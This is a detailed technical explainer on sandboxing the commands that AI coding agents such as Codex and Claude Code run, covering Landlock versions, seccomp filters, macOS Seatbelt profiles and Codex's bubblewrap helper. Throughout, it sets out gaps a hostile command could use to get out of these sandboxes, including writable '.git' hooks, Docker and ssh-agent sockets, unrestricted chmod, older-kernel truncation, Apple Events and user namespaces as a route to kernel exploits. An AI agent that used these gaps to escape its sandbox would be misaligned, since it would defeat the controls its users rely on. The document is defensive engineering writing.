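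These rights do not cover other protocols. Some kernels mistakenly applied the TCP rights to related protocols, including Multipath TCP, which lets one connection use several network routes. A later fix exempted them. Multipath TCP falls back to ordinary TCP when the other side does not support it, so where the kernel has it enabled, a hostile test could use it to contact an ordinary server despite Ana's ruleset. Salaün (2026), in *[GIT PULL] Landlock fix for v7.2-rc4* also corrected the handling of TCP Fast Open, which lets a program send its first data while it is still connecting.

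Ana's launcher should therefore keep its seccomp filter, which blocks internet sockets of any protocol. If the tests need a local web server, she has to relax the filter, and Landlock's port rules then start to matter.

### Sockets and signals on the same machine

The seccomp filter allows Unix-domain sockets because many programs depend on them, but some of these sockets connect to programs with much more authority than a test. The Docker service, which runs containers, normally listens on a socket in the file system. A user who can connect to it can usually start a container as root with access to the whole disk. Similarly, `ssh-agent` holds Ana's unlocked SSH keys and signs login requests with them, so a test that reaches its socket can use her keys even if it cannot read them.

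Landlock gained control over such connections in two steps. Abstract sockets have names that exist only in the kernel, not in the file system. According to Salaün (2024), in *[GIT PULL] Landlock fix for v6.12-rc7 #2*, Linux 6.12 introduced limits on connecting to them and on sending signals. A ruleset can restrict either operation to processes in its own domain or nested ones, but it cannot make exceptions. With the signal limit, a test cannot kill Ana's editor or the coding agent that started the test.

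In 2026, Salaün's *[GIT PULL] Landlock update for v7.1-rc1* extended the restrictions to sockets with a path, including Docker's. A rule can allow connections to sockets under a particular directory, so Ana could let her tests reach a database under `/run/postgresql` but not Docker. The restriction applies only to servers that started outside the sandbox, so a test needs no rule to connect to a socket it created itself.

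### Twelve versions

Each extension to Landlock has a new interface version, which a program can ask the kernel for.

| Version | Linux release | What the version added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.13 | access to files and directories |
| 2 | 5.19 | moving and linking files between directories |
| 3 | 6.2 | truncating files |
| 4 | 6.7 | listening on and connecting to TCP ports |
| 5 | 6.10 | control commands to devices |
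| 6 | 6.12 | abstract sockets and signals |
| 7 | 6.15 | control over which denials the kernel logs |
| 8 | 7.0 | restricting all threads of a process at once |
| 9 | 7.1 | sockets with a path in the file system |
| 10 | 7.2 | UDP ports; silencing selected log entries |
| 11 | 7.3 | setting no_new_privs as part of enforcement |
| 12 | 7.4, still in testing in November 2026 | Linux capabilities and namespaces |

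The link between version 12 and Linux 7.4 is an inference. Salaün's *Landlock* (2026), in the June edition for Linux 7.2, stops at version 10. Version 11 came with Salaün's *[GIT PULL] Landlock update for v7.3-rc1*, which contains nothing on capabilities or namespaces. The October documentation covers both, and developers were submitting changes for Linux 7.4 that month. Torvalds's *Linux 7.4-rc2* (2026) announced the second test release on 8 November.

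Version 11 may be the newest version available to many users for some time. *Linux Kernel 7.4 RC1 is Officially Released* (sk, 2026) reports that the kernel's developers plan to make 7.3 the next long-term release. Long-term releases receive fixes for years, and many distributions adopt them.

Version 11 adds a flag that sets no_new_privs only if the Landlock restriction succeeds. Programs that tolerate failure used to set no_new_privs first and then try to apply the ruleset. If the second step failed and the program carried on, it was unconfined but could no longer start `sudo` with root's powers.

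Landlock ABI version 7 added logging, which can help a launcher's developers see what a command tried to do. The default settings suit programs that confine themselves. The kernel logs their denials, which probably indicate a bug or an attack, but stops logging once they execute another program. Ana's launcher would have to enable logging after exec for denials from `make` to appear in the log. Linux 7.3 also added trace events, which report denials regardless of the log settings.

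The code has grown along with the interface. Salaün reported test coverage for 1,129 lines in November 2024 and for 2,571 in August 2026, though the two counts come from different tools. Some of the additions are fixes, including one for a flaw that let a program widen its access by moving or linking files after someone had moved a directory out of a bind mount.

### Linux capabilities and namespaces

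Version 12 deals with a way around the limits on root's powers. An unprivileged process can normally create a user namespace, a private set of user IDs, and hold every Linux capability inside it. These capabilities let the process reach kernel code for mounting disks or configuring firewalls that is otherwise reserved for root, though they do not let it read other users' files. The no_new_privs flag does not prevent this because the process gains the capabilities without executing a privileged program.

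Salaün (2026), in *[PATCH v2 0/9] Landlock*, lists kernel vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit only through capabilities gained in this way, including two groups from 2026 known as Dirty Frag and Fragnesia. Security advisories recommended temporarily disabling unprivileged user namespaces, which on most machines would also break programs that use namespaces for sandboxing.

A seccomp filter can refuse some of the calls that create namespaces, but the newer `clone3` takes its flags in a structure in memory, which a filter cannot read. The July version of the proposal, *[PATCH v3 00/12] Landlock* (2026), notes that container tools therefore block `clone3` entirely. Landlock can check the flags because its hook runs after the kernel has copied them.

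A ruleset handles capabilities and namespaces separately. Salaün recommends handling both, because restricting only one leaves part of this kernel code reachable. An ordinary build needs neither, so Ana's launcher could handle both and grant nothing. If her tests start a web browser whose sandbox relies on namespaces, the browser will fail or run without that sandbox.

### What stays possible inside the sandbox

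Landlock checks a file when a process opens it, not when the process reads or writes through the descriptor. Files that the launcher opened before restricting itself therefore stay usable, and another process can pass in descriptors for more files. The rights to truncate a file and to send control commands to a device are also attached to the descriptor, so a process may be able to truncate a file through a descriptor opened before the restriction but not through one opened after it.

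Nearly every command inherits a descriptor for the terminal. Linux has traditionally let a program insert characters into its terminal's input as if the user had typed them. On an older system, a hostile test could use this to insert a command that Ana's shell would run after the tests finished. Current kernels allow only privileged processes to do this unless an administrator has changed the setting. A launcher can avoid the risk by connecting the command to pipes instead of the terminal.

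Landlock has no access right for several calls that act on files, including `stat`, `access`, `chdir`, `chmod`, `chown`, `utime`, `setxattr`, `flock` and `fcntl`. If a test can guess a file's path, it can use `stat` to find out whether the file exists and how large it is. More seriously, it can use `chmod` on any file that Ana owns. It could remove her permission to read her photographs, or make her SSH key readable to other users of the machine. The test could not read the key, because Landlock would still block it from opening the file.

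A seccomp filter could block `chmod`, but only for every file at once, and builds often use `chmod` to make their output executable. Capsicum can restrict permission changes on individual files because changing a file's permissions requires a right on its descriptor.

### Best-effort enforcement

If a program requests a right that its kernel does not support, the kernel returns an error and creates no ruleset. Salaün therefore recommends that programs check the interface version when they start and drop whatever the kernel does not support. The sample code in the documentation removes the unsupported rights from the handled list and then from each rule. If the kernel has no Landlock, the sample prints a message and returns normally without applying any restrictions.

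The same launcher therefore confines `make test` differently on different machines. Debian 12 has Linux 6.1, which offers Landlock version 2. There the launcher cannot restrict truncation, so a hostile test can cut all of Ana's photographs to zero length even though it cannot open them for writing. It can also use the network and kill her other processes. Ubuntu 24.04 was released with Linux 6.8, which offers version 4. There the launcher can block truncation and TCP connections, but not UDP packets or a connection to Docker.

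Landlock may be unavailable even on a recent kernel, because it must be compiled in and listed among the security modules that start at boot. The version query returns one error if Landlock was not compiled in and another if it is disabled.

Best effort makes sense for a program that confines itself. An image viewer with a partial sandbox is safer than one with none, and users would not want a viewer that refused to start on an older system. Salaün similarly argues that a program may leave its user worse off if it switches off its sandbox because a fix for a known Landlock bug is missing.

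The argument is weaker for a launcher, whose users may allow a command only because they believe it is confined. Ana might let an agent run tests from an unfamiliar project, believing that they cannot damage her photographs. On Debian 12 they could, and she would see no sign of this in the program's behaviour. A launcher can set a minimum version and, on anything older, refuse to run the command or ask her first. It can use seccomp to make up for missing network rights, but not for the missing truncation right, because a filter that blocked truncation would also stop the build from overwriting its own output.

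### Speed and use

Landlock slows programs mainly when they open, create or move files, because the kernel has to look for rules in each parent directory. Reading or writing a file that is already open requires no such search. A large build that opens many headers deep in the directory tree should therefore slow down more than a program that mostly does calculations. In his message about the 7.0 changes, Salaün says that reorganising the data structures improved performance, but he gives no measurements. The few microseconds that Tunney's wrapper adds to a command's start do not include the time taken by these later checks.

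Programs that use Landlock include Tunney's wrapper and the compression tool `xz`, but there are no counts of its use like those for pledge and unveil. The attacker who inserted a backdoor into `xz` in 2024 also sabotaged its compile-time check for Landlock support. A stray full stop made the check's small test program invalid, so the check failed on every machine and `xz` was built without the sandbox.

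The Landlock project's newsletter reports that `xz` 5.6.2 repaired the check, and describes the sabotage as a sign that Landlock hinders attackers. One case is weak evidence for that, but it exposes a weakness of the best-effort approach. The build handled a broken check the same way as an old kernel, so nobody who compiled `xz` got an error.

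## How Seatbelt confines commands on macOS

macOS has neither Landlock nor any of the other four mechanisms, so coding agents on a Mac use Apple's own sandbox, Seatbelt. It grew out of the TrustedBSD framework for mandatory access control, which Robert Watson and others developed for FreeBSD. Unlike SELinux, Seatbelt lets any program apply a policy to itself, so a launcher can write a new one for each command.

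According to *Sandboxing on macOS* (2024), the macOS kernel has around 300 hooks where a security module can refuse an operation. Most correspond to system calls or file operations. Seatbelt is a kernel extension that uses many of these hooks.

### From a profile to a confined process

A launcher can use `sandbox-exec`, a command that comes with macOS. It takes a command to run and a profile, which is a text that lists what the process may do. As Apple's *SANDBOX-EXEC(1)* (2017) describes, the profile can be in a file (`-f`) or on the command line (`-p`), and `-D` sets a parameter such as the project's path. Ana's launcher would start `make test` in three steps:

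1. `sandbox-exec` calls a library that compiles the profile into bytecode.
2. It passes the bytecode to the kernel, which attaches the profile to the `sandbox-exec` process itself.
3. It then executes `make` in its own place. The profile stays attached, and the compilers and tests that `make` starts inherit it.

No process can remove its profile or attach one to a process that is already running.

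When a command tries to open a file, Seatbelt first checks a system-wide policy that covers every process. If that policy permits the operation, Seatbelt runs the bytecode of the command's own profile. Each instruction either checks a condition, such as whether the file's path matches a pattern, and jumps to one of two instructions depending on the result, or allows or denies the operation. A denied call normally fails with EPERM, and the kernel logs the denial.

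A confined process can't apply a second profile, whereas seccomp and Landlock let programs add further layers. If Ana's tests start a web browser that uses Seatbelt to confine its own processes, as Chromium does, the browser's sandbox would fail inside hers. She would have to switch it off or run those tests outside her own sandbox.

A profile can let a confined process gain access to more files later. A program outside the sandbox can issue a token for a file it can access, and the confined process can use the token to access that file if its profile has a rule for that class of token. The effect resembles passing a descriptor to a process in Capsicum's capability mode. The profile below has no such rule, so tokens have no effect under it.

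### A profile for the test command

Profiles use a dialect of the programming language Scheme. Home directories on a Mac are under `/Users`, so Ana's project is in `/Users/ana/shop`. This profile expresses the policy for her tests and also protects the project's Git directory:

```scheme
(version 1)
(deny default)
(allow process-exec process-fork)
(allow sysctl-read file-read-metadata)
(allow file-read* (literal "/") (subpath "/System") (subpath "/usr")
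    (subpath "/bin") (subpath "/Library") (subpath "/private/etc")
    (literal "/dev/null") (subpath (param "PROJECT")))
(allow file-write-data (literal "/dev/null"))
(allow file-write* (require-all
    (subpath (param "PROJECT"))
    (require-not (subpath (param "GIT")))))
```

The launcher would save it as `test.sb` and run:

```sh
sandbox-exec -D PROJECT=/Users/ana/shop \
    -D GIT=/Users/ana/shop/.git -f test.sb make test
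```

The second line refuses everything that no other rule allows. `literal` matches one path, and `subpath` matches everything in a directory. The tests can't read Ana's SSH keys because no read rule covers `/Users/ana/.ssh`. They also can't access the network or Unix-domain sockets such as Docker's, because the profile has no network rules.

The last rule allows writing in the project except in `.git`, an exception that Landlock can't express. Seatbelt compares a file's path with the rules, so a profile can also refuse access to a path that doesn't exist yet. The launcher has to give the real path, without symbolic links, so the profile names `/private/etc` instead of `/etc`, which is a link to it.

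`file-write*` covers changes to a file's permissions as well as its contents, so a hostile test can't `chmod` Ana's keys, which it could do under Landlock. The test can still learn the size of any file, because the profile allows `file-read-metadata` everywhere. The security company Trail of Bits also allows this in its suggested starting profile, along with starting programs and reading system settings.

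If the tests start a web server, Ana can add rules that allow connections to `localhost:8080`. Unlike a Landlock port rule, these rules cover only her own machine. A real build would probably also need more read rules, such as one for Xcode in `/Applications`, and a place to write temporary files.

### The profile that Codex builds

Codex itself runs unconfined and starts each command through `sandbox-exec`. Agent Safehouse's *OpenAI Codex CLI* (2026), an analysis of the source code as of February, found that Codex always uses the full path `/usr/bin/sandbox-exec`. An attacker therefore can't substitute another program by placing it earlier in the search path.

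Codex assembles the profile from a fixed base and rules that depend on the user's settings. The base denies everything by default, then allows a command to start programs, signal processes in the same sandbox, write to `/dev/null` and open terminals. It also allows semaphores because Python's multiprocessing library needs them. A command may read only the system settings that the base lists, such as the number of processors and the amount of memory, whereas Ana's profile allows it to read all of them.

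By default, commands can read files throughout the disk. If a user restricts reading, tools still need to read their system files, so Codex can add a curated set of platform rules. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes this set as an alternative to allowing all of `/System`.

In `workspace-write` mode, Codex lets commands write to the project directory and the system's temporary directories. Within them, it keeps `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` read-only because changes there could affect what later runs outside the sandbox. If `.git` is a file that points to a directory elsewhere, Codex protects that directory too.

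The rules that Agent Safehouse found exclude these paths with `subpath`, as Ana's profile does. The library *zerobox-sandboxing 0.3.3*, whose profile code appears to derive from Codex's, also excludes each path with `literal`. According to a comment in the code, `subpath` alone would let a command create the protected directory itself, for example with `mkdir .codex`. Ana's launcher should therefore also exclude `.git` with `literal`.

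The same library converts patterns for unreadable files, such as `*.env`, into regular expressions. It blocks deleting these files as well as reading them, so that a command can't find out whether a secret file exists by trying to delete it.

Codex's network rules depend on whether network access is on and whether the user has enabled Codex's proxy, which runs on the same machine and filters connections by destination. With network access off, Codex adds no network rules. With access on and no proxy, the command can connect anywhere. With both on, the profile allows connections only to the proxy's local port, such as `localhost:43128`. In the zerobox code, if the proxy configuration has no usable local port, the command has no internet access.

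OpenAI has also simplified the profile. In March 2026, *permissions* (bolinfest, 2026) removed optional macOS-specific permissions that Codex could grant to individual commands. These permissions required extra code for approvals and settings, and the developers no longer wanted to offer them.

### Programs that fail under a narrow profile

A profile that lists each permitted operation can break programs in ways that are hard to diagnose. In *Mojo compiler crashes inside Codex sandbox on macOS*, a user found that the Mojo language's compiler crashed under Codex's default profile because it couldn't read the size of the processor's caches. The profile didn't list that operation, although permitting it would do little for an attacker.

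An operating system update can cause the same problem. According to *Sandbox fails to initialize for zsh on macOS 26 Tahoe (darwin25)*, a bug report for Cursor's command-line agent, the shell `zsh` reads several hardware settings when it starts on macOS 26. The agent's profile didn't allow these reads, so every command the agent ran through `zsh` failed without an error message. `bash` worked normally under the same profile.

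Long profiles can also exceed limits in Apple's compiler. Lix is a tool for building software packages, and its developers wanted to restrict each build to the files it depended on. For builds with very many dependencies, `sandbox-exec` either crashed or rejected the profile because one part exceeded 65,535 bytes. Jade Lovelace's report, *Crashing in sandbox-exec (FB16964888)*, includes a crash log from March 2025. A coding agent is unlikely to reach these limits if its profile allows a few directories, but it might if the profile lists every permitted file.

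### Authority held by macOS services

Programs on a Mac get much of what they need by sending messages to other processes. A service that looks up names, checks certificates or opens applications runs outside the command's sandbox with its own authority. A profile can allow a command to contact a service by name, but it generally can't limit what the service then does. Access to a service therefore adds to the command's authority, as an inherited channel to Casper does under Capsicum.

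Apple Events are messages that one application uses to control another. The `open` command uses them to start applications, and `osascript` uses them to run scripts. According to the documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, its Seatbelt profile blocks these messages by default. If a user allows them, a sandboxed command can start other applications outside the sandbox without a prompt. It can also send scripts to running applications, though macOS first asks the user for consent. If Ana allowed Apple Events, a hostile test could write a program into her project and have it opened with her full authority, outside the sandbox's file and network rules.

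When a user turns on network access in Codex, its Seatbelt profile also gives commands some additional local access. Commands can contact several services used for name lookups and encrypted connections. One of them, `com.apple.SecurityServer`, also handles requests for passwords in the user's keychain. Seatbelt no longer blocks those requests, but the service makes its own checks, so access to it doesn't give a command every password. Commands can also write to the user's cache directory, because encrypted connections need this.

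Chromium's *Mac Sandbox V2 Design Doc* sets a good rule, which is to list every service and other system resource a process may use and analyse the safety of each before allowing it. Chromium's developers can do this because they know their browser's code. The makers of a coding agent have to guess which services other people's tools will need, and each complaint about a broken tool gives them a reason to allow another service.

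### Deprecated, but still in use

Apple marks `sandbox-exec` as deprecated in the manual page and tells developers to adopt App Sandbox, which Mac App Store applications must use. By 2019, the command had already carried this warning for at least two major versions of macOS and still worked (jmmv.dev, 2019).

A more serious objection is that Apple doesn't document the profile language for outside developers, so agent makers have to work out the rules from examples, logs and experiments. Replying to Lovelace's report, an Apple support engineer called custom profiles unsupported and the language an implementation detail, so Apple could change the meaning of a rule without notice. The engineer suggested trying App Sandbox, which non-app code can also use. But App Sandbox has a predefined policy that depends largely on permissions attached to the program, and users grant access to further files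 by choosing them in a dialogue. A launcher that needs different directories for each command can't easily use it.

Apple's own software depends on Seatbelt, which is the usual reason given for why Apple can't abandon it. The support engineer confirmed that App Sandbox uses the same underlying implementation, and Apple's published source code for the WebKit browser engine includes a profile in the same language. Browsers from other companies rely on Seatbelt too. This is good evidence that the kernel mechanism will survive, but weaker evidence that Apple will keep letting outside programs supply their own profiles, because Apple could reserve that ability for its own software.

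macOS 27, the version current in autumn 2026, shows that Apple is willing to withdraw part of the interface. Besides custom profiles, Seatbelt had long offered a few ready-made ones. The *Apple Sandbox Guide v1.0* (2011) lists profiles that forbid network use, forbid writing or allow only pure computation. Janiyan (2026), in *sandbox-darwin.c*, reported that OpenSSH no longer compiled with Apple's new developer tools because the pure-computation profile was missing. The manual now warns that macOS will kill programs built with those tools if they try to use a ready-made profile.

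Tucker (2026), in *sandbox-darwin.c*, proposed a patch that lets OpenSSH compile without its macOS sandbox where the profile is missing, and asked Apple for help with a replacement. Schwarze (2026), in *sandbox-darwin.c*, removed Seatbelt support from `mandoc`, which Apple has used as its standard manual page formatter since 2022. He argued that security code that silently stops working could give users a false sense of security, and he knew of no replacement that free software could use.

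That warning doesn't cover the custom profiles that Codex and Claude Code supply. In October 2026, Anthropic's documentation still named Seatbelt as the sandbox that Claude Code uses on macOS. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026), an OpenAI engineering post from 18 November, describes macOS as one of the systems where Codex enforces file and network limits. Apple was testing macOS 27.3 that month, so the post is indirect evidence that custom profiles still work on the new system.

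Apple has strengthened other protections for users' files. Reguła (2026), in *Crossing the Golden Gate*, found that macOS 27 stopped Terminal from reading Firefox's data folder, but not that of the password manager MacPass. Tsai (2026), in *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3*, describes new settings that encourage users to give an application access to chosen folders instead of the whole disk. These permissions apply to a whole application, such as Ana's terminal, so they can't give `make test` less access than the other commands she runs there.

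If Apple withdrew custom profiles, agent makers would have no easy substitute. Lovelace considered two for Lix, a system extension and a virtual machine. A system extension would have to go through Apple's approval process for distributed software, a serious obstacle for an open-source project whose users build it themselves. A virtual machine would be hard to implement.

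## How Codex confines a command on Linux

macOS supplies `sandbox-exec` for starting a command under a profile. Linux has no standard counterpart, so OpenAI's developers wrote one for Codex, a helper program called `codex-linux-sandbox`. The helper restricts itself and then executes the command that the model chose. In 2025 it did this with Landlock and seccomp. Since March 2026 its default has been seccomp together with bubblewrap, a tool that starts a command with its own view of the file system, the running processes and the network.

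The default policy has stayed broadly the same and matches the one on macOS. Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* says that a command can read files almost anywhere, write in the workspace (the project, temporary directories and any others the user adds) and use the internet only if the user allows it. Ana's policy for `make test` is stricter because it also keeps the command from reading her SSH keys.

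### A helper instead of a restricted thread

Codex's earliest Linux sandbox used a thread in the agent's own process instead of a separate helper. Landlock and seccomp can restrict a single thread, so Codex started a new one, restricted it and launched the command from there. The command inherited the restrictions, while the agent's other threads could still contact OpenAI's servers.

The developers replaced this arrangement on 23 May 2025. In their commit message, OpenAI's *fix*, they called the restricted thread neat but harder to reason about, and said it required different code for macOS and Linux. Another change finally prompted the replacement, because it forced Codex to assemble the command's environment variables in an unexpected way to keep the old method working. These reasons concern maintenance rather than a security hole. The restricted thread ran only Codex's own code before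 it launched the command, so hostile code had no chance to attack the unrestricted threads that shared its memory.

The new arrangement resembles `sandbox-exec`, but OpenAI wanted to keep distributing Codex as a single program file. So Codex executes its own file a second time, with `codex-linux-sandbox` as the first argument, `argv[0]`, which by convention is the program's name. Whenever Codex starts, it checks this argument, and if it finds that name, it acts as the helper instead of the agent. The version of Codex for Node.js, a system for running JavaScript programs, includes the helper as a separate file.

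To run `make test`, the 2025 helper took four steps:

1. It set no_new_privs.
2. It installed a seccomp filter that refused network use.
3. It applied a Landlock ruleset that allowed reading everywhere and writing in the workspace.
4. It called exec and became `make`.

The helper did this before starting any other threads, so the restrictions covered the whole process. The compiler and the tests inherited them from `make`. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*, which appeared on Simon Willison's website in November 2025, describes the same combination of Landlock for files and seccomp for the network.

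### The change to bubblewrap

Landlock can't make an exception inside a writable directory, so the ruleset left the project's `.git` directory writable, and a hostile test could add a Git hook there.

Linux can supply the missing exception by mounting a directory on top of itself and making the new mount read-only, even if the directory is otherwise writable. Codex's developers first tried to combine such mounts with Landlock, setting up the mounts before the helper applied the ruleset. They removed this step on 15 January 2026, according to the file history in OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox* (2026).

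On 2 February they added a copy of bubblewrap to Codex and compiled it into the program. For the rest of that month, Codex kept using Landlock unless users turned on bubblewrap with the `use_linux_sandbox_bwrap` setting. In March, the commit *refactor* made bubblewrap the default and replaced that setting with `use_legacy_landlock`, which switches back to the old design. OpenAI says users received the change in version 0.115.

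While bubblewrap was optional, Codex displayed an announcement inviting users to try it for "stronger filesystem and network controls than Landlock alone". The one example given was keeping `.git` and `.codex` read-only inside a writable workspace. The `.codex` directory can hold settings for Codex, so a command that could write there might loosen the restrictions on later commands.

This supports the explanation that OpenAI gave up Landlock because it could not protect `.git`, and so does the way Codex handles file policies. Users can now define policies with read-only or unreadable areas inside a writable directory. According to the helper's README, *codex-linux-sandbox* (2026), Codex enforces these policies with bubblewrap even if the user has asked for Landlock, because the exceptions would otherwise be lost.

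Protecting `.git` was probably not the only reason, since the announcement also mentions the network. Another advantage of read-only mounts over Landlock is that they block every change to a file, including `chmod`, which Landlock doesn't restrict, and truncation, which its oldest versions don't restrict.

Homebrew, a package manager for macOS and Linux, made the opposite change. Nesbitt (2026), who helps maintain Homebrew, writes in *Package Manager Sandboxing* that the project introduced a bubblewrap sandbox for Linux builds in June 2026 and had replaced it with Landlock by July. Landlock is part of the kernel and works inside unprivileged Docker containers. The maintainers of opam, OCaml's package manager, began considering the same change in September.

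The two decisions are compatible. A package manager can build in a new directory that contains nothing worth protecting, so it has little need for read-only exceptions. Codex works in the directory where Ana keeps her project's history, so OpenAI had more reason to accept the drawbacks of mounts.

### The four namespaces

Bubblewrap (`bwrap`) relies on Linux namespaces. A namespace gives a process and its children their own version of a resource that all processes on the machine normally share. Codex uses four kinds of namespace to confine a command.

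| Namespace | What it separates | Effect on `make test` |
|---|---|---|
| User | user IDs and Linux capabilities | lets bubblewrap set up the sandbox without root |
| Mount | the list of mounted file systems | can make files read-only for the tests while Ana's other programs still write to them |
| Process (PID) | process numbers | prevents the tests from signalling her editor or the agent |
| Network | network interfaces, addresses and ports | leaves the tests without a connection to the outside |

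The user namespace has to come first because creating any of the other three requires a Linux capability that Ana doesn't have. Bubblewrap has every capability inside its new user namespace, so it can create the other namespaces and arrange the mounts. It gives up these capabilities before it starts the command. The command still runs under Ana's user ID, so it can read her files and write in her project.

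The process namespace also helps with cleanup. Bubblewrap is the first process in the namespace, and when it exits, the kernel kills all the others, so a hostile test can't leave a program running in the background after `make test` finishes. The kernel also kills the background servers that some build tools start to speed up the next build, so those tools may run more slowly under Codex.

### Starting `make test` in 2026

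Suppose that Ana's project has a `.git` directory but no `.codex` directory. To run `make test`, the helper starts bubblewrap with a command roughly like this:

```sh
bwrap \
    --ro-bind / / \
    --dev /dev \
    --bind /tmp /tmp \
    --bind /home/ana/shop /home/ana/shop \
    --ro-bind /home/ana/shop/.git /home/ana/shop/.git \
    --ro-bind /dev/null /home/ana/shop/.codex \
    --unshare-user --unshare-pid --unshare-net \
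    --proc /proc \
    -- codex-linux-sandbox make test
```

The option `--ro-bind / /` mounts the whole file system read-only at its usual place, so the compiler finds `/usr/include/stdio.h` at the normal path and `make` needs no changes. If a test tries to overwrite `/home/ana/photos/cat.jpg`, the kernel returns the error EROFS, which most programs report as "Read-only file system". The line for `/dev` is necessary because many programs write to `/dev/null`, and bubblewrap's ordinary mounts don't give access to devices.

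The two `--bind` lines mount `/tmp` and the project again, this time writable. A later mount covers an earlier one at the same place, so the tests can write to both but can only read everything around them.

Next, bubblewrap mounts `.git` read-only over the writable project. The tests can still read the project's history, but they can't add a hook. They also can't rename `.git` and put a new directory in its place, because the kernel refuses to rename a mount point. However, `git commit` fails inside the sandbox because it has to write to `.git`.

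As on macOS, Codex also protects the directory that a `.git` file points to, and protected paths that don't exist yet. If `.codex` is missing, the helper mounts `/dev/null` at that path so that the test can't create a directory there. If several levels of a protected path are missing, the helper blocks the first missing one. It treats symbolic links the same way, since a test could otherwise redirect a link to its own files.

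The three `--unshare` options create the user, process and network namespaces, and Bubblewrap creates the mount namespace automatically. The `--proc` option mounts a new `/proc`, the directory where Linux presents information about running processes, so that it shows only the processes in the sandbox. Some containers don't permit this mount, and the helper has an option to omit it.

Once bubblewrap has set up the sandbox, it starts the helper again inside it. The helper then sets no_new_privs, installs the seccomp filter and executes `make`. Setting no_new_privs or installing the filter earlier could interfere with bubblewrap. Bubblewrap has to open a socket to configure the new network namespace, and a network filter might block that. Some systems also install `bwrap` as a set-user-ID program owned by root, and under no_new_privs it would start without root's powers.

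Codex uses the user's installed copy of `bwrap` if there is one, and otherwise the copy compiled into Codex. It looks for the installed copy in the directories listed in PATH but skips the current working directory, because a hostile project could include its own program named `bwrap`, which Codex might run with all of Ana's authority. On macOS, Codex avoids this problem by using the full path of `sandbox-exec`. The Linux method is slightly weaker, because a user might have added another directory to both PATH and the workspace.

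### What the seccomp filter adds

A test in an empty network namespace can't reach an outside server, even if it can create an internet socket, because no interface leads out of the namespace. The seccomp filter is still necessary because a network namespace doesn't isolate every kind of socket.

The network namespace separates Unix-domain sockets that have abstract names, but not those that have a path, such as Docker's, which is normally at `/run/docker.sock`. The read-only mount doesn't help either, because connecting to a socket doesn't change anything on the disk. Without a filter that refuses `connect`, a test could therefore still connect to Docker or `ssh-agent` and use their authority.

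*Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* (2026), a third-party guide, lists `connect`, `bind` and `sendto` as calls that the filter refuses. Programs use these calls to contact a server, claim an address for their own server and send data to an address, respectively. According to the guide, the filter refuses them in the mode in which Codex sends traffic through its proxy, but this is probably wrong, since a command that can't call `connect` can't reach a proxy. The list makes more sense for the default mode, in which commands have no network access.

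The README in *codex-linux-sandbox* describes a different restriction for proxy mode, in which the filter stops the command from creating new Unix-domain sockets. This suggests that the default filter allows commands to create them, as many build tools do to communicate with their child processes.

The default filter is stricter than necessary for tests that start a local web server. Bubblewrap gives the new network namespace its own loopback interface, which carries a machine's connections to itself. A test could safely run a server on port 8080 there, because no process outside the namespace could reach it. But if the filter blocks `bind` and `connect`, the test fails, and seccomp can't make an exception for local addresses.

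The namespace covers gaps in the filter. If a test created an internet socket in a way the filter didn't recognise, for instance through io_uring, the socket would have nowhere to connect. Codex still has to keep its own open connection to OpenAI from passing to the command, because neither mechanism would block the command from using it.

### Where bubblewrap does not work

Codex's first design needed only a kernel with seccomp and Landlock. The current design also needs permission to create user namespaces, which some systems restrict.

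Ubuntu does so through AppArmor, its mandatory access control system. OpenAI's *Sandbox* advises Linux users to install the `bubblewrap` package before using Codex. On Ubuntu 25.04 this should be enough, because Ubuntu includes an AppArmor profile that lets `bwrap` create the namespace. On Ubuntu 24.04, users may also have to install an extra package, copy the profile from it and load that profile into the kernel. AppArmor normally matches a profile to a program by its path, so a profile for `/usr/bin/bwrap` doesn't cover the copy inside Codex. This helps explain why OpenAI prefers the installed version.

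If the profile doesn't solve the problem, OpenAI suggests a command that turns off Ubuntu's restriction. Making the sandbox work this way removes a protection from the whole system, because every program can then create user namespaces. Codex warns at startup if `bwrap` is missing or can't create the namespace.

Containers often cause the same problem, because Docker's default settings prevent programs inside a container from creating namespaces or mounting file systems. Even before Codex adopted bubblewrap, documentation from the time of its first design warned that the sandbox might not work in a container that lacked support for Landlock or seccomp (Glama keeps a copy). But Homebrew's experience suggests that Landlock works in more containers than bubblewrap does.

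OpenAI recommends that users in this situation set up the container to provide the isolation and run Codex inside it without its own sandbox. The container protects the rest of the machine, but code in a hostile project can steal anything inside the container, including the user's Codex credentials. OpenAI therefore limits this advice to trusted projects. It also offers an example container with `bubblewrap` and a firewall, in which Codex can use its own sandbox if the container has the necessary permissions.

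Version 0.115 also ended support for the first version of Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL1), which runs Linux programs on Windows without a Linux kernel and can't provide the namespaces that bubblewrap needs. WSL2 runs a Linux kernel in a virtual machine, and Codex's sandbox works there as usual.

### More kernel code within reach

Ubuntu restricts user namespaces because attackers can use them to reach kernel vulnerabilities such as Dirty Frag and Fragnesia. Ana could have turned user namespaces off with Codex's first design, but now she has to leave them available, at least to `bwrap`. If she disables them in response to a security advisory, she also loses Codex's default sandbox.

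Bubblewrap drops all capabilities before it starts Codex's command. But none of the restrictions listed in the README prevents a hostile test from creating another user namespace and gaining new capabilities inside it. The test could then try to exploit a kernel bug, and if it succeeded, neither the mounts nor the filter would confine it. Ubuntu's profile reduces this danger by denying capabilities to the programs that `bwrap` starts. Bubblewrap's `--disable-userns` option forbids further user namespaces, but it would break tests that start a web browser with its own sandbox.

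OpenAI's choice still seems reasonable on a developer's laptop. An attacker can exploit a writable `.git` directory with a few lines of shell script that run when Ana next commits, whereas exploiting user namespaces requires a kernel vulnerability that she hasn't yet patched. The trade-off could be different on a shared server, where one kernel exploit would expose every user.

### The Landlock fallback

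Codex kept the Landlock design after the change as an option that users have to turn on. In April 2026, the README in *codex-linux-sandbox* still described it as available through the `use_legacy_landlock` setting, and a guide published in May listed it too. If `bwrap` is missing, Codex uses its own copy of bubblewrap and doesn't switch to Landlock.

*Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* instead describes Codex as switching automatically to Landlock if bubblewrap is unavailable or the kernel is older than version 5.13. The second condition can't be right, because those kernels don't have Landlock. Other descriptions of Codex are out of date. In September 2026, Nesbitt still described its Linux sandbox as Landlock plus seccomp, while the OpenAI documentation he linked to names `bwrap` plus seccomp as the default. Codex's command names add to the confusion. Ana can try out the sandbox on any command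 with `codex sandbox linux`, but the older name `codex sandbox landlock` also works.

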